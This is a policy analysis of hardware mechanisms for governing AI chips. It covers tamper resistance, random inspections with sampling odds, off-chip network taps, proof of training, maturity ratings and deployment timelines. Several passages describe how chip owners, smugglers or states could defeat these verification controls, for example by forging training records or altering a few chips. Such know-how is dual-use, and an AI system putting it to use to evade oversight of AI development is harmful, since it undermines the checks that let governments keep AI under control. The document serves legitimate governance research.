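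Chipmakers' security practices are also weak. The experts said that hardware companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to attack their products. When Baker and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had no programme to pay outsiders who found flaws, and companies with one rarely offered more than $100,000. A black-market buyer could offer far more than $100,000 for a flaw that unlocked smuggled chips, since 10,000 H100s are worth $300 million at the $30,000 each that Baker and colleagues use. Nvidia's chips also lack a dedicated security area, which the experts thought would be easier to protect than the more general processor Nvidia uses.

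The other four problems would remain even if chipmakers took more care:

- **Speed competes with security.** Extra checks can slow a chip down, and fixing a flaw can delay its release.
- **The verifier may not trust the maker.** China would have reason to suspect American chips of containing backdoors, and the reverse.
- **The owner controls the surroundings.** They decide what else is in the server and who can get at it.
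- **Nobody can patch a circuit.** If the flaw is in the hardware, the only complete repair may be a new chip. Replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

A state that distrusts the chipmaker can check chips by taking them apart. Specialists remove a chip's layers one at a time and photograph each under an electron microscope, as companies already do in patent disputes. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, and the process destroys the chip, so the state would check a random sample and perhaps only the part of each chip that handles security. It would have to confirm that the chips match the published design and that the design has no backdoor. The state would also need someone to revoke the chipmaker's key for approving firmware.

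These problems are partly financial, because chipmakers earn little from making chips that resist tampering by their own customers. In *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Rekhi, Goren and Guo (2026) suggest pilot projects and purchasing rules. A government that buys many AI chips could require them to resist tampering. That would probably help most with the weak practices and do little about the distrust between rival states.

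### Settling for evidence of tampering

Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof. He compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors cannot physically stop a country from diverting nuclear material but have a good chance of finding out. By this standard, defeating a control has to cost companies and smaller groups more than complying with it, and an attack by a state has to leave traces. Baker and colleagues likewise require only that secure boot be tamper-evident, provided inspectors visit at random.

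The inspectors can work with samples. If they examine 300 of a site's 10,000 chips and the owner has altered k of them, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − 0.97ᵏ

Inspectors who sample 300 chips have a 95% chance of finding an altered one if the owner has altered 100, but only a 26% chance if the owner has altered ten. To have a 95% chance of finding one of those ten, they would have to examine about 2,600 chips or take a new sample of 300 ten times. Sampling therefore works well against an owner who has to alter many chips, but poorly against the bridge described above.

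Tamper evidence also works only against owners who mind being caught. A smuggler who has moved his chips to a secret site will never show them to an inspector. A government might decide to break an agreement openly or refuse the next inspection. Baker and colleagues would count a refusal as a violation, which warns the other parties but doesn't stop the chips from running. The warning is less useful the more the government can train before the others respond.

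Inspections require access to some of a country's most secret buildings. In nuclear arms control, the host country's staff accompany inspectors everywhere, and Baker and colleagues propose the same for data centres. An inspector who only looks at seals and enclosures does not need to see the models or code.

### Moving the checks off the chip

A separate device beside the AI chip avoids several of these problems. It doesn't have to run a model, so its designers can put security before speed. The parties can add it to chips already in use, and replace it if someone finds a flaw. The two main kinds that Baker and colleagues discuss are network taps and sensors such as power meters.

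A tap would be most useful between individual chips, where traffic runs at terabytes per second. Adding one there would require redesigning the connections, which are proprietary and partly built into the chip's package. At the edge of a server, the equipment is easier to change and traffic is closer to 100 GB per second, but a tap would miss everything that stays inside the server. Even at that rate, the traffic would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds, so the tap could store only samples.

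The owner also has to be sure that the tap isn't a spying device. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple, open design, keep the devices off the internet and take apart a random sample of them. The verifier needs tamper-evident seals on the taps. A tap cannot read encrypted traffic unless the owner shares the key. The draft SL5 standard requires such encryption in a weight enclave, so a data centre that follows it would have to give the verifier's equipment a way to read the traffic.

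To analyse what the taps record, Baker and colleagues propose a small computing centre that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and runs the computers in an inner room. The owner controls the room around it, blocks cables and radio signals, and makes sure that nobody carries out a drive. Model weights can enter the inner room, but little more than a verdict has to leave it, so the arrangement works much like a very strict upload limit.

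One job for such a centre is to check how a model was trained. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights and records which data came next. The verifier picks some stretches of the training at random, repeats them on its own computers and checks whether it gets roughly the same weights. Researchers call this proof of learning or proof of training. It doesn't require trust in the developer's chips, but a dishonest developer may be able to forge records of training that never happened. Ansari reports that nobody has yet proved a version secure or made one that works for the largest models.

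The verifier may also need the same kind of chip as the developer to repeat the work, and a backdoor in that chip could affect the result. The verifier could instead emulate the chip on trusted hardware, but one of the experts estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times.

Measurements from outside the chip are also less precise. If a verifier's estimate for a site with 100,000 chips could be off by 5%, 5,000 chips might be doing undeclared work. Baker and colleagues think that off-chip checks suit agreements in which a small undeclared share doesn't matter much. That share matters more as training methods improve. More measuring devices would reduce the error, but one per chip would mean making and installing millions. One per rack would be much cheaper but less exact.

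### How mature the mechanisms are

Ansari's April 2026 review rates 20 mechanisms, including some that don't involve special hardware.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud companies' billing records, inspections, export controls, rough estimates from power use |
| Near-term | Location checks in software, a register of chips, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires R&D | Metering on the chip, proof of training, flexHEG, off-switches |
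| Speculative | Limits on links built into the chip, training runs that start only with several states' signatures |

He finds that the mechanisms an international treaty needs most are the least mature. This is largely right, since four of the six mechanisms he puts at the core of a treaty require R&D (metering, proof of training, flexHEG and off-switches). The other two, physical inspections and controls on chip factories and their equipment, are important exceptions because governments can largely use them now.

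The ratings are based on published literature, without tests or a panel of experts, and Ansari notes that chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead than they have said. Parts of the review are also out of date. For example, it describes Nvidia's confidential mode as limited to a single GPU, but Asad and Grunseid have run it on eight Blackwell chips at once.

For metering, Ansari compares three designs:

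| Design | Advantage | Weakness against the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of small security blocks across the chip | An attacker has to defeat many of them | Every block is exposed, and each is too small to hold many defences |
| One guarantee processor in an enclosure | Engineers can concentrate the protection in one place | One successful attack is enough |
| The chip's existing performance counters | Cheapest, because the circuits are already there | The firmware can reach them, and Nvidia designed them for debugging |

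He doubts that the 40,000 transistors per block in Petrie's design leave enough room for protection against induced faults and power measurements. Space is unlikely to be the obstacle, since 10,000 blocks would take up only 1.5% of an H100's transistors even if the protections tripled the size of each block. The extra power and design work could matter more, and Ansari says proposals of this kind leave them out.

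When he wrote, nobody had manufactured the security blocks or the flexHEG design, or tested either against physical attacks. This is consistent with *Can hardware save us from software*, a post on the forum LessWrong, which reports that flexHEG's developers successfully demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024 but that the technology was not ready for use. According to the post, flexHEG projects received about $4 million in funding that month, less than half the minimum that Petrie and Aarne later estimated a working system would need.

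### How long deployment would take

Ansari relies on CNAS's January 2024 estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, plus four years for the new chips to spread. If work had begun then, on-chip controls would have come into wide use between mid-2029 and early 2032.

Most of that work remains to be done for the more ambitious designs. If chip firms started at the beginning of 2027 and the estimate is right, they would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. Simpler controls have arrived sooner. Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence within two and a half years of the CNAS report, but it is software that the owner installs, and it doesn't have to resist attacks by the owner.

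The delay matters because governments can impose such controls only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari's own rough judgement is that this advantage will erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. If the pessimistic date is right, even the fastest schedule would now finish at about the time buyers can get good chips elsewhere.

### Old chips, new weaknesses and simpler tools

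Chips sold while new controls are being developed will lack them. O'Gara and colleagues therefore consider additions to existing chips especially valuable, and are less hopeful about anything that requires a major redesign. Supporters of new designs can answer that AI chips age quickly. O'Gara and colleagues assume a working life of around three years, with a new generation every two. Frequent replacement also limits the damage from a flaw in the controls, because the next generation can correct it and attackers have to start over. But old chips still work after their owners buy new ones, and smugglers would have good reason to prefer chips without controls.

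A control can also create weaknesses, because it adds a key that someone could steal and a channel that could leak data. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which would have let American agencies listen to encrypted phone calls. Critics objected to the surveillance and found flaws in the technology, and few people used it. More recently, China questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips. CSIS expects disputes like this to help chip companies in countries such as France, Germany and Israel, even if their products are no better.

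Proponents answer that the controls could apply only to AI chips for data centres, which O'Gara and colleagues put at less than 0.00025% of all chips made in 2023. Baker and colleagues also describe a licensing scheme that would let the verifier learn which chips were running but not switch any of them off. A few of the owner's own chips would approve the licences, and the verifier would monitor all communication with those chips.

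Simpler tools may be enough for some purposes. Ansari concludes that a government can regulate domestic companies using cloud providers' records, customer identity checks and the power to close accounts. These measures don't require new chips, but they don't cover companies that own their computers. For agreements between states, Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. Governments could introduce both with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work in a country that punishes people for talking.

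Supporters of on-chip controls reply that similar mechanisms already work at scale. CNAS points to defence products, iPhones and Google's data centres. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for research proposals, cites the iPhone and Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining. The mining limit is a poor example, since miners found a way around it. The iPhone is a much better one, because Apple has to secure it against the person holding it. But the iPhone's security depends on regular updates, which most people want for their phones, whereas the owner of a restricted AI chip would have a reason to refuse them.
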